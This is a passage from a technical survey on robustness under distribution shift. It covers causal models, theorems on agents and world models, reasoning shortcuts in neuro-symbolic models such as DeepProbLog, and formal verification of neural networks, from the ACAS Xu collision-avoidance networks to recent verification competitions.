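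They proved that the usefulness of this approach depends on the margin, the difference in error between the candidate models in the new population. Beyond a minimum that does not depend on the margin, the number of new examples needed grows in proportion to 1/margin. In the skin cancer model, the margin between using all four features and only the three stable ones is 0.083 at t = 1.5 and 3.83 at t = 6, so this part of the bound is about 46 times as large for the milder shift. They also proved that with too few examples for the margin, no algorithm can reliably do as well as the better candidate. Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the shift is large, and even incomplete knowledge can help.

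Causal models may also adapt to a change faster, because fewer of their parts need updating. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, using a cause and an effect with K possible values each. If the distribution of the cause changes, a model that follows the causal direction must relearn K numbers, whereas one built in the reverse direction must relearn K² + K. For K = 20, that is 20 against 420, and the causal model adapted faster. But when the effect changed instead, the reverse model was sometimes faster.

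### A theorem about agents that cope with many shifts

In these tests, people chose the causal features or the training method. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider any agent that makes good decisions under many shifts, however it was built or trained. They measure its decisions by regret, the difference between the best possible expected score and the agent's. They proved that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of shifts, its decisions determine a causal model of everything that affects its score, which is approximate if regret is low and exact if regret is zero.

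The shifts include every local intervention, which changes one variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5 to it. They also include every random mixture of such interventions, even on variables the agent cannot observe. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score, as in diagnosis, and that the best decision depends on the environment. It holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only where the probabilities take very particular values.

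The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor must guess whether an unseen patient has a certain side effect, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. In the patient's ward, a share q of the patients received a drug that causes the side effect with probability p, and the rest received something that rules it out. A perfect doctor guesses "yes" once q × p exceeds 50%. If the doctor's answer changes at q = 62.5%, then p is 0.5/0.625, or 80%.

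The same kind of question about patients who did not take the drug gives the probability of the side effect without it. (For a probability below 50%, the rest of the ward must have the side effect for certain.) If the two probabilities differ, the drug influences the side effect. The full proof extends this method to every variable that affects the score.

An imperfect doctor gives less precise information. With a regret of up to 0.1, the doctor's answer could change at any q between 56% and 69%, so we could infer only that p is between 73% and 89%. Richens and Everitt proved that for small regret, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the regret. We may not be able to recover weak causal relations at all.

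The theorem concerns the information in the agent's decisions. It does not imply that a neural network stores a causal diagram in any recognisable form. The decisions of an agent that copes with fewer shifts would probably reveal only part of the causal model.

### A theorem about agents that reach many goals

The 2024 theorem excludes agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as robots. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for them. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent receives goals made up of a sequence of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times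 the best possible. The error in the world model that we can recover from its behaviour is then at most

√{ 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] }

where P is the true probability. For an outcome with P = 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the limit is 75 percentage points if n = 2, which is useless, but 7.5 points if n = 101.

This proof uses either-or goals. For example, a robot that will push a sticky door 100 times might have to bet on whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times. If the robot switches bets at around k = 70, the door opens on about 70% of pushes. Even an optimal agent need not reveal anything about these probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes.

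The limit on the error is too loose to be useful for rare events. With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and an outcome that has a 1% probability, the limit is 1.5 percentage points, so the agent could behave as if the outcome never happened and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. This matters if people want to use such a model to predict whether an agent is safe.

### Why the theorems and the tests are compatible

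The 2024 theorem is about causal models, but Nastl and Hardt tested models restricted to causal features, which is a much cruder use of causal knowledge. In the skin cancer example, an agent that has the whole causal model and knows the size of the shift can subtract t from x₃ before using it. Its error is then 1/3 for every t, which is lower than the error of any model in the table when t is above zero. The agent can use both symptoms because it knows from the causal model how to correct the one that changed, whereas a model restricted to the causes loses the information in the symptoms.

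The theorem also requires low regret under every local intervention and mixture, while each of the 16 tasks had one new domain, often only mildly different from the old ones. Nastl and Hardt suggest that if domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best predictor in one is also the best in the others. Low regret under such a narrow set of shifts may require little causal knowledge.

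Neither theorem implies that people must build causal structure in. An agent could learn it from varied experience, and Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives it an incentive to do so. But the data must contain enough information. A joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not by itself show which causes which, so an agent that has seen only such data cannot reliably handle both covariate shift and label shift. In the pneumonia example of Lipton and colleagues, the missing information came from medical knowledge. An agent could also get it from experiments, from data collected under different conditions or from what people have written.

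Both theorems also assume that the list of variables or states is fixed in advance. Richens and Everitt note that adding a new variable is not naturally an intervention on the existing ones. An agent could therefore meet their standard perfectly for known diseases and still have no correct answer for the first patient with a new one.

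## Logic rules on top of a neural network: the digit-addition task

Nastl and Hardt had to judge which features cause an outcome such as diabetes, and may have misjudged some. Other knowledge is certain, such as the rule for adding two numbers. A neuro-symbolic model combines such rules with a neural network. The network recognises concepts in the input, and a logical or probabilistic component reasons with them.

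The standard test of this idea is a digit-addition task from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). Each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits and their sum, with no labels for the individual digits. An ordinary neural network can treat the task as classification with 19 categories, the sums from 0 to 18, but it then has to learn to add as well as to recognise digits. DeepProbLog is a programming language in which the programmer writes the addition rule in one line, so the network only has to learn to recognise single digits.

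### From digit probabilities to a sum

The network gives each image a probability for every digit. DeepProbLog then finds all the pairs of digits that produce a given sum and adds up their probabilities. In general, for an input x, a label y and a set of concepts c,

P(y | x) = sum of P(c | x) over every c for which the rule gives y

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. Early in training, the network gives the first image a 60% probability of being a 3 and 40% of being a 5. It gives the second image an 80% probability of being a 5 and 20% of being a 3. Two pairs add up to 8:

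P(8) = P(3, 5) + P(5, 3) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56

Two 5s would make 10, with a probability of 32%, and two 3s would make 6, with a probability of 12%.

The training label is 8, so training raises the probability of that sum, currently 0.56. The calculation uses only addition and multiplication, so it can be differentiated with respect to each digit probability, and ordinary neural network training can use those derivatives to adjust the network. The pair (3, 5) contributes 0.48 of the 0.56, or 86%. The network had given the first image a 60% probability of being a 3, so training raises its score for 3 in proportion to the difference, 0.26, and lowers its score for 5 by the same amount.

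The same arithmetic can reinforce a mistake. If the network had initially favoured a 5 in the first image and a 3 in the second, the label 8 would have strengthened that misreading. Other examples, such as two 3s labelled 6, would have to correct it.

A label can also provide much more information about one concept than about another. Manhaeve and colleagues describe a game in which the player wins if at least one of two coins lands heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. The network gives the first coin a 90% probability of heads and the second 20%, and half the balls are red, so the probability of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 96%. Raising the first coin's probability of heads by one percentage point adds 0.4 points to the probability of winning. The same change to the second coin adds only 0.05 points, because that coin matters only if the first lands tails and the ball is not red.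 A win therefore provides very little information about the second coin for training the network.

Two digits have only 100 possible combinations, but 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million. DeepProbLog shortens the sum over these combinations by turning the rule into a probabilistic circuit, the kind of model described earlier, though the calculation can still be too large in the worst case.

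### What the rule guarantees

For every input, including out-of-distribution ones, DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any label that contradicts the recognised concepts under the rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out that some other neuro-symbolic designs lack this guarantee. The semantic loss, for example, uses the rule only as a penalty during training, so the trained network may break the rule on new inputs.

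The logic rules guarantee that the answer follows from the digits the network recognises, but not that those digits match the pictures. Given photographs of two twigs, the system would still classify each one as a digit and add the two digits correctly.

The other main benefit is that the trained digit network can be reused to add longer numbers without further training, because the programmer only has to replace the rule. With the new rule, the system can work out that 38 + 25 = 63, while a classifier trained to choose among 19 sums has no output for 63. But reuse works only if the network has learned to recognise each digit correctly.

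### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can get every sum right while misreading the digits, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Let g stand for the true concepts in an input and β(g) for the label that the rule gives them. A mapping α describes what the network recognises when the true concepts are g. The mapping is a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

although α(g) differs from g for at least one g.

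Marconato and colleagues give the example of a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 mappings fit the training set, and 59 of them are wrong. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

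This is underspecification, as in D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic model, because a sum constrains only a combination of two digits.

The full digit-addition task has no shortcuts if the training data include every pair of digits and the same network reads each image separately. Two copies of a digit d have the sum 2d, which identifies d. A network that processes both images at once could still swap the two digits, because the sum would be the same.

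Many rules are less informative than addition. The exclusive-or rule takes two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gets the right answer. If the network processes both digits together, there are 15 shortcuts instead of one.

Even in tasks without shortcuts, accurate labels are weaker evidence of accurate concepts than they may seem. For two digits, Marconato and colleagues describe an upper bound on the rate of digit errors that is proportional to the square root of the rate of wrong sums. Cutting wrong sums by a factor of 100 therefore lowers the bound only by a factor of 10.

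### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

Marconato and colleagues' main example is a car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training labels record only whether the car should stop or go. Suppose the network learns to classify red lights as pedestrians and pedestrians as red lights, and engineers later put it in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian.

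| In the scene | What the network recognises | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop (correct) | Stop (should go) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop (correct) | Go (should stop) |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) | Stop (correct) |

The car's decisions are right in all four situations, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the swap. The ambulance drives at pedestrians, even though its new rule is correct and the pedestrians may look exactly like those in the training images. The error appears because the new rule distinguishes between two concepts that the old rule treated alike.

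One of the main attractions of neuro-symbolic models is that their rules can be changed without retraining, but this is dangerous when the model has learned a reasoning shortcut. If a car's model has swapped the concepts of pedestrian and red light, its explanations are wrong too, since it reports a red light when it stops for a pedestrian. The swap would also undermine any formal proof about what the car does when it "recognises a pedestrian".

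Shortcuts do no harm if the rule never changes and people care only about the final answer. For example, a car that always has to stop for two things gains nothing from telling them apart.

### Right answers from wrong concepts in benchmarks

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collects eight tasks that are prone to shortcuts, covering arithmetic, visual logic and driving. One arithmetic task uses only the digits 0 to 4. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) reduces that task's training data to four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. It shows that two wrong mappings of the digits still get all four sums right. One reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and the other reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2.

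A model with either mapping labels every training pair correctly, although it reads only two of the five digits correctly. Of the 11 other possible pairs of these digits, it would get only one sum right, 1 + 1.

Real networks often learn wrong concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested four neuro-symbolic systems on a task in which each training pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones. DeepProbLog and a system trained with the semantic loss each recognised 8% of the digits correctly, no better than guessing. Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, scored 13%. CCN+, which also uses degrees of truth but guarantees that its outputs satisfy the rule, scored 3%. On images of coloured shapes, where the model has to detect a logical pattern, DeepProbLog recognised 39% of the shapes and colours.

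The benchmark's real driving scenes come from BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images labelled with the actions open to the driver. A model has to work out which of four actions are possible from about 20 concepts, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. DeepProbLog's F1 score for the concepts was only 0.08. Its collapse score, roughly the share of possible concept values that the network never uses, was 82%. Bortolotti and colleagues provide no out-of-distribution version of these images, so researchers have to use the suite's computer-generated driving scenes to study changed conditions.

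Fixed rules can still help when the concepts are wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that have to learn the rule as well as the concepts. In its example, the task is to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can get all the training answers right by reducing each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1 instead of 1, so the model gets every such pair wrong. With a fixed rule for addition, the same crude concepts would have given the right answer. Bortolotti and colleagues also found that popular remedies for reasoning shortcuts did not carry over to models that learn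 their own rules.

### Concept labels and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training images. This can be expensive. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misclassify the concepts in the rest.

A cheaper method uses prototypes. The network turns each image into a point in space, and the prototype for a concept is the average of the points for a few labelled images. The probability of a concept then depends on how close a new image lies to its prototype:

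P(concept k) = exp(−dₖ²) / sum of exp(−d²) over all competing concepts

where dₖ is the distance to the prototype for k. If the squared distances to the prototypes for 3 and 5 are 1 and 3, and all other prototypes are far away, the probability of a 3 is about 88%. Training on the sums can still adjust the network, but it has to keep images near prototypes that they resemble.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on the task with even and odd pairs. The table gives digit-recognition F1 scores for three of the four systems.

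| Remedy | Extra labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reward for using all digits evenly | None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Requirement to reconstruct the image | None | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Concept labels for two digits | Every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Concept labels and reward for even use | Every 4 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
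| Prototypes | One image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Prototypes were the only remedy in the table that worked for all three systems, and they needed just ten labelled images. On the coloured shapes, they raised DeepProbLog's concept accuracy from 39% to 94%. Most of that gain came from the labels, because a network pretrained on altered copies of the same labelled images reached 92%. The prototypes also improved the final answers on this task. A true shortcut leaves the answers correct, so this improvement suggests that part of the original problem was ordinary training failure.

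The method was much less effective when some concepts had no labelled examples. On the coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one such concept and to 0.42 with two.

The results on real driving scenes were much weaker. With 126 images labelled for 21 concepts each, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score from 0.08 to 0.16, but the gain is uncertain because the reported spreads were 0.13 and 0.15. Collapse fell more clearly, from 82% to 35%. Marconato and colleagues' comparison of remedies also lists neither concept labels nor prototypes as preventing all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Concepts such as "obstacle" vary much more in appearance than digits, which form neat visual clusters.

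Andolfi and Giunchiglia also varied the number of driving images that had action labels but no concept labels. As this number grew, a standard DeepProbLog model became much worse at predicting concepts, even though it also trained on the images with concept labels. The prototype model stayed stable. Extra data with only action labels can therefore make concept predictions worse, because they strengthen the training signal for actions without adding any direct signal for concepts.

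Large pretrained models could supply concept labels cheaply. Marconato and colleagues, citing work from 2025, warn that such models can mislabel even basic concepts. Models have improved greatly since then, and labelling with them is probably now the most practical remedy when the concepts are as common as pedestrians and red lights. It is less promising for specialised concepts that are rare in the models' training data.

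### Several tasks at once

Training one network on several tasks with different rules can also rule out shortcuts, because a wrong mapping would have to satisfy all the rules to fit the training data. In the example with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, also recording whether the first digit in each training example is larger than the second reduces the number of possible mappings from 60 to 15.

Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the product instead. This leaves four mappings, although they state that only the correct one survives. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and it could swap 2 and 3 in the same way. Using the sum, the product and the comparison together leaves only the correct mapping.

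This remedy needs no concept labels, but someone has to find suitable tasks and label examples for each. For pedestrians and red lights, an obvious choice would be a task like the ambulance one, with examples in which a pedestrian and a red light require different actions. Choosing such tasks requires people to anticipate which distinctions will matter later. Marconato and colleagues list the approach as successful on digit addition but untested on the visual logic and driving tasks.

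### Ensembles that disagree about concepts

Some methods leave the shortcuts in place and try to make the model uncertain about the affected concepts. One method, bears, trains an ensemble of 5 to 10 networks and adds a loss term that encourages them to learn different concepts while still getting the labels right. If half the networks swap pedestrians and red lights, the ensemble gives a pedestrian a 50% probability of being a red light. All the networks still predict that the car should stop, and they all classify green lights the same way, which the rule treats differently from pedestrians and red lights.

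An ordinary ensemble might not reveal this uncertainty, because all its members could learn the same shortcut. Marconato and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic models are usually very confident about wrong concepts, and that bears reduces this overconfidence more than other Bayesian methods do. People can also use its uncertainty to choose which concepts to label first, which reduces the number of labels needed. However, bears requires training several networks.

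A single network often cannot express this kind of uncertainty, because many neuro-symbolic systems treat concepts as independent given the image. In the exclusive-or task, suppose the image shows 1 and 0. A model that accounts for the shortcut should give 50% to (1, 0) and 50% to (0, 1), both of which produce the correct label. If the model instead treats the digits as independent and gives each a 50% chance of being 1, all four pairs get 25%. Two of them, (0, 0) and (1, 1), produce the wrong label, so the correct label gets only 50%. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step. It matched or improved on bears in calibration and in recognising concepts out of distribution.

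### Checking for shortcuts before training

Whether shortcuts exist depends largely on the rule and on which combinations of concepts the training data cover, so researchers can look for them before training. Takemura and colleagues use a program that takes the rules and the intended meaning of each network output, then searches for any other assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules.

In one example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight assignments of digits to outputs satisfy these rules, even if each output must stand for a different digit. Fixing the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two assignments. Fixing the first output as 0 as well leaves only the intended one. In practice, fixing an output means using labelled examples to make sure it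 has the right meaning.

Takemura and colleagues proved that if a task has no shortcuts, swapping any two meanings must break a rule. But a task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the previous output, with 0 following 2. Every swap of two meanings breaks a rule, yet the assignments 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the rules. A full check has to search all the assignments, and no known method is fast in every case.

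Takemura and colleagues applied the check to eight benchmark tasks. Requiring every output to have a different meaning removed all shortcuts in two of them. For the arithmetic tasks, fixing one or two outputs was enough. BDD-OIA had at least 10,000 shortcuts, where the search stopped, and the repair procedure removed them only by fixing all 21 of the model's outputs. On the computer-generated driving scenes, the procedure did not remove all shortcuts within 100 steps. The visual and driving tasks used only two to eight made-up examples, so a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts, but it could not rule out swapping pedestrians and red lights under a rule that treats them alike.

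The check covers only the listed concepts, and the theory assumes that those concepts determine the label. Suppose the training data also include drivers stopping for fallen trees, but the rule mentions only pedestrians and red lights. The network can then predict the correct label only by classifying a fallen tree as a pedestrian or a red light, which would corrupt the concepts it learns.

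## Formal verification, from aircraft collision avoidance to driving rules

A neuro-symbolic model applies its rules correctly to every input, but its answers also depend on a neural network. Test scores are usually the only evidence of how that network behaves. Formal verification can add a proof that covers every input in a stated set, so the proof still holds if rare inputs in that set become more common. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University produced such proofs for a family of small networks designed to keep aircraft apart.

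### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, possibly too much for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they then trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

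Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores each of the five possible advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. There is a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

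*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that these networks should have. One is that "clear of conflict" must never get the lowest score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching fast. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances and speeds vary continuously, so no number of tests can cover them all.

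### Splitting on ReLU units

The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is active) or 0 otherwise (inactive). If we knew which units were active, the network would be a linear function, and a standard algorithm could quickly check whether any input violates the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

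A network with one input x and two ReLUs shows how a verifier can avoid trying every combination:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The verifier searches for an x where y exceeds 1. If the first unit is active, x is positive, so the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, y = −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds. If either had, the verifier would have returned the violating x as a counterexample.

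Splitting on the first unit also settled the second. The Reluplex algorithm uses this effect. It starts with a tentative solution that may violate some of the ReLU equations, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after five repairs. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Reluplex proved the property about approaching aircraft for all 42 networks to which it applied in a total of just under eight hours. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

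One refutation exposed a real fault. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network was supposed to repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already suggested that the network differed from the original table in this way, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

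Another refuted property turned out to be a poor specification. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers judged it acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Here the counterexamples prompted people to reconsider the specification. If a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and there are no counterexamples to prompt a review.

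Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that its results were sound, though they monitored it for errors. The properties also concern only the advice, so proving that aircraft following it will avoid each other would also require a model of how they fly.

### Verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which attracted eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds per network on what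 appears to be the property about distant, slower aircraft. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks it finished. Part of the gain comes from better hardware.

The winner's results on other networks varied widely.

| Networks | Adjustable numbers per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
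| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

In the last three rows, each property is that a network's answer for a particular image stays correct if the pixel values change slightly. The VGG-16 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Difficulty depends on a network's operations as well as its size, and the transformers, though tiny, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers.

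Training a network to be verifiable makes proofs easier but lowers its accuracy. Ordinary networks classify about 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while one trained to be verifiable classified 83.5% correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, the verifier proved that this network would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, was 57.2% accurate on unaltered images, and the verifier could prove that it would stay correct for 35.5% of images.

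Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and penalised the winner for one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties but received ten penalties elsewhere. False proofs on the transformers could easily go unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require tools to output proofs that others can check. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers had produced it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

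### Bound propagation

The best tools in the competition rely on bound propagation, which calculates limits on each unit's output and passes them to the next layer. The simplest version uses intervals. In the network with two ReLUs, each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1, because the calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, which no x can cause.

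α,β-CROWN instead bounds each unit by a straight line in x. For x between −1 and 1,

max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The two right-hand sides add up to exactly 1, which proves the property without splitting the problem. In larger networks, linear bounds are usually also too loose, so the tool splits the problem and calculates tighter bounds for each part.

Barring rounding errors and bugs, bound propagation never proves a false property. But if it fails to prove a property, the property may still be true, because the bounds may be too loose.

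### Bounds through a logical rule

The same method can continue through a logical rule. Suppose a car must brake if there is a red light or an obstacle. For every image in some set, bound propagation shows that the network gives a red light a probability r between 0.85 and 0.95, and an obstacle a probability o between 0.10 and 0.30. If the model treats the two as independent,

P(brake) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − o)

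This rises with both r and o, so it ranges from 1 − 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.865 to 1 − 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.965. Without assuming independence, we could conclude only that P(brake) lies between 0.85 and 1.

The computed range also depends on how the formula is written. If a program computes the same probability as r + (1 − r)o, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.855 to 0.995, because it can use a high value for one occurrence of r and a low value for the other.

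*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for models such as DeepProbLog. The exact limits always occur where each concept's probability is at one end of its range, so with n concepts there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check. For each one, the program must add up the probabilities of all the true-or-false assignments that satisfy the rule. The paper shows that the whole task is NP^#P-hard. The NP part is the search over combinations, and the #P part is the sum, a weighted form of counting solutions. Turning the rule into a circuit beforehand does the hard part of the counting once, but the search must be repeated for every image.

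Their method avoids the search by attaching the circuit to the neural network and propagating intervals through both as one large network. They tested it on sums of two to six digits and compared it with a method that calculates exact limits for the circuit. For sums of five digits with tiny changes to the pixels, the exact method proved that 78.3% would stay correct, and the interval method proved this for 76.7%. The interval method finished every test on a single processor thread. The exact method could use up to 1,024 threads, but for the largest pixel changes it verified no sum of five or six digits within 72 hours.

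### A driving rule on dashcam images

Manginas and colleagues also tested a driving property on about 630 dashcam frames, after training on roughly 2,500 others. One network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The property combines two rules: a red light or a car in front requires braking, and the car must do exactly one of braking and accelerating. The circuit computes the probability that both rules hold:

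P(rules hold) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × [1 − P(red light)] × [1 − P(car in front)]

In the researchers' example, the probabilities are 70% for braking, 30% for accelerating, 60% for a red light and 80% for a car in front. The probability that the car either brakes or accelerates with no red light and no car in front is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 72.4%. A frame counts as verified if this probability stays above 50% for every permitted change to the pixels.

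With changes of up to 0.00001 per pixel value, the method verified 96.8% of the test frames, taking about 0.09 seconds each. The share fell to 82.6% at 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and zero at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the largest change tested is only about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is about 0.004. The networks may be more robust than these figures suggest, because interval bounds are loose. Manginas and colleagues expect tighter bounds and specially trained networks to improve the results.

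The property is also a weaker safety guarantee than it seems, because it only requires the two networks to agree. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, P(red light) is close to 0 and P(accelerate) is close to 1, so the formula gives nearly 100%. The verifier can then certify a frame in which the car drives through a red light.

Some researchers give up proof to check a wider range of rules. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) used labels from a conventional verifier to train a small network that helps judge whether a plan obeys a rule written in ordinary language. The system was over 90% accurate in four areas, including driving. It also estimates the probability that each judgement is correct, but this estimate assumes that new plans come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so distribution shift can invalidate it.

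### A generative model as the specification

Fog changes thousands of pixels substantially and in a coordinated way, so a limit on the change to each pixel describes it badly. Nobody has a short formula for all the foggy versions of a photograph either. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used a generative model instead. Their generator G takes a photograph x and a short list of numbers z, and outputs an altered version of the photograph. For a chosen limit δ, the property is

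for every z with size at most δ, the classifier gives G(x, z) the correct label

The verifier treats the generator and classifier as one network with z as its input, so a question about fog becomes the standard problem of checking a network over a small range of inputs. Generators often end in units whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, which many verifiers could not handle precisely. Wu and colleagues enclosed each curve between straight lines and tightened the lines wherever the verifier returned a false counterexample.

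Of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that an ordinary classifier labelled correctly, the method proved robustness to fog for 84 at δ = 0.1, 64 at δ = 0.2 and 11 at δ = 0.5. For brightness, it did so for 97, 96 and 86 at the same values of δ. On handwritten digits at δ = 0.1, training on generated examples of the shift raised the share of proved cases from 62% to 87%. Invariant risk minimization, the method for learning stable features, did better than ordinary training at δ = 0.05 (91% against 73%) but worse at δ = 0.1 (37% against 62%).

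These proofs cover only images the generator can produce. If it learned from thin daytime fog and cannot produce dense fog lit by headlights, the proof does not cover dense fog. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a theorem that a well-trained generator can, with high probability, produce an image close to a real shifted one, but the theorem applies only to the kind of shift in the training data. The generator is itself purely data-driven, so it can fail in unfamiliar weather just as the classifier can. In these experiments, the training fog was also artificial, added to clear photographs by a program. δ has no physical unit, so a proof at δ = 0.2 does not correspond to any particular visibility in metres.

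When a proof fails, people can look at the counterexample to see where the weakness is. It is in the classifier if the foggy image is realistic, and in the generator if the image is absurd.

Three benchmarks in the 2026 competition continue this approach, and the best tools proved or refuted almost all of their properties. One benchmark applies a learned slanting distortion to handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 cases. Another tests a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, using a generator to produce the view for each position and heading. The winning tool proved 59 of this benchmark's 60 properties and refuted the other.

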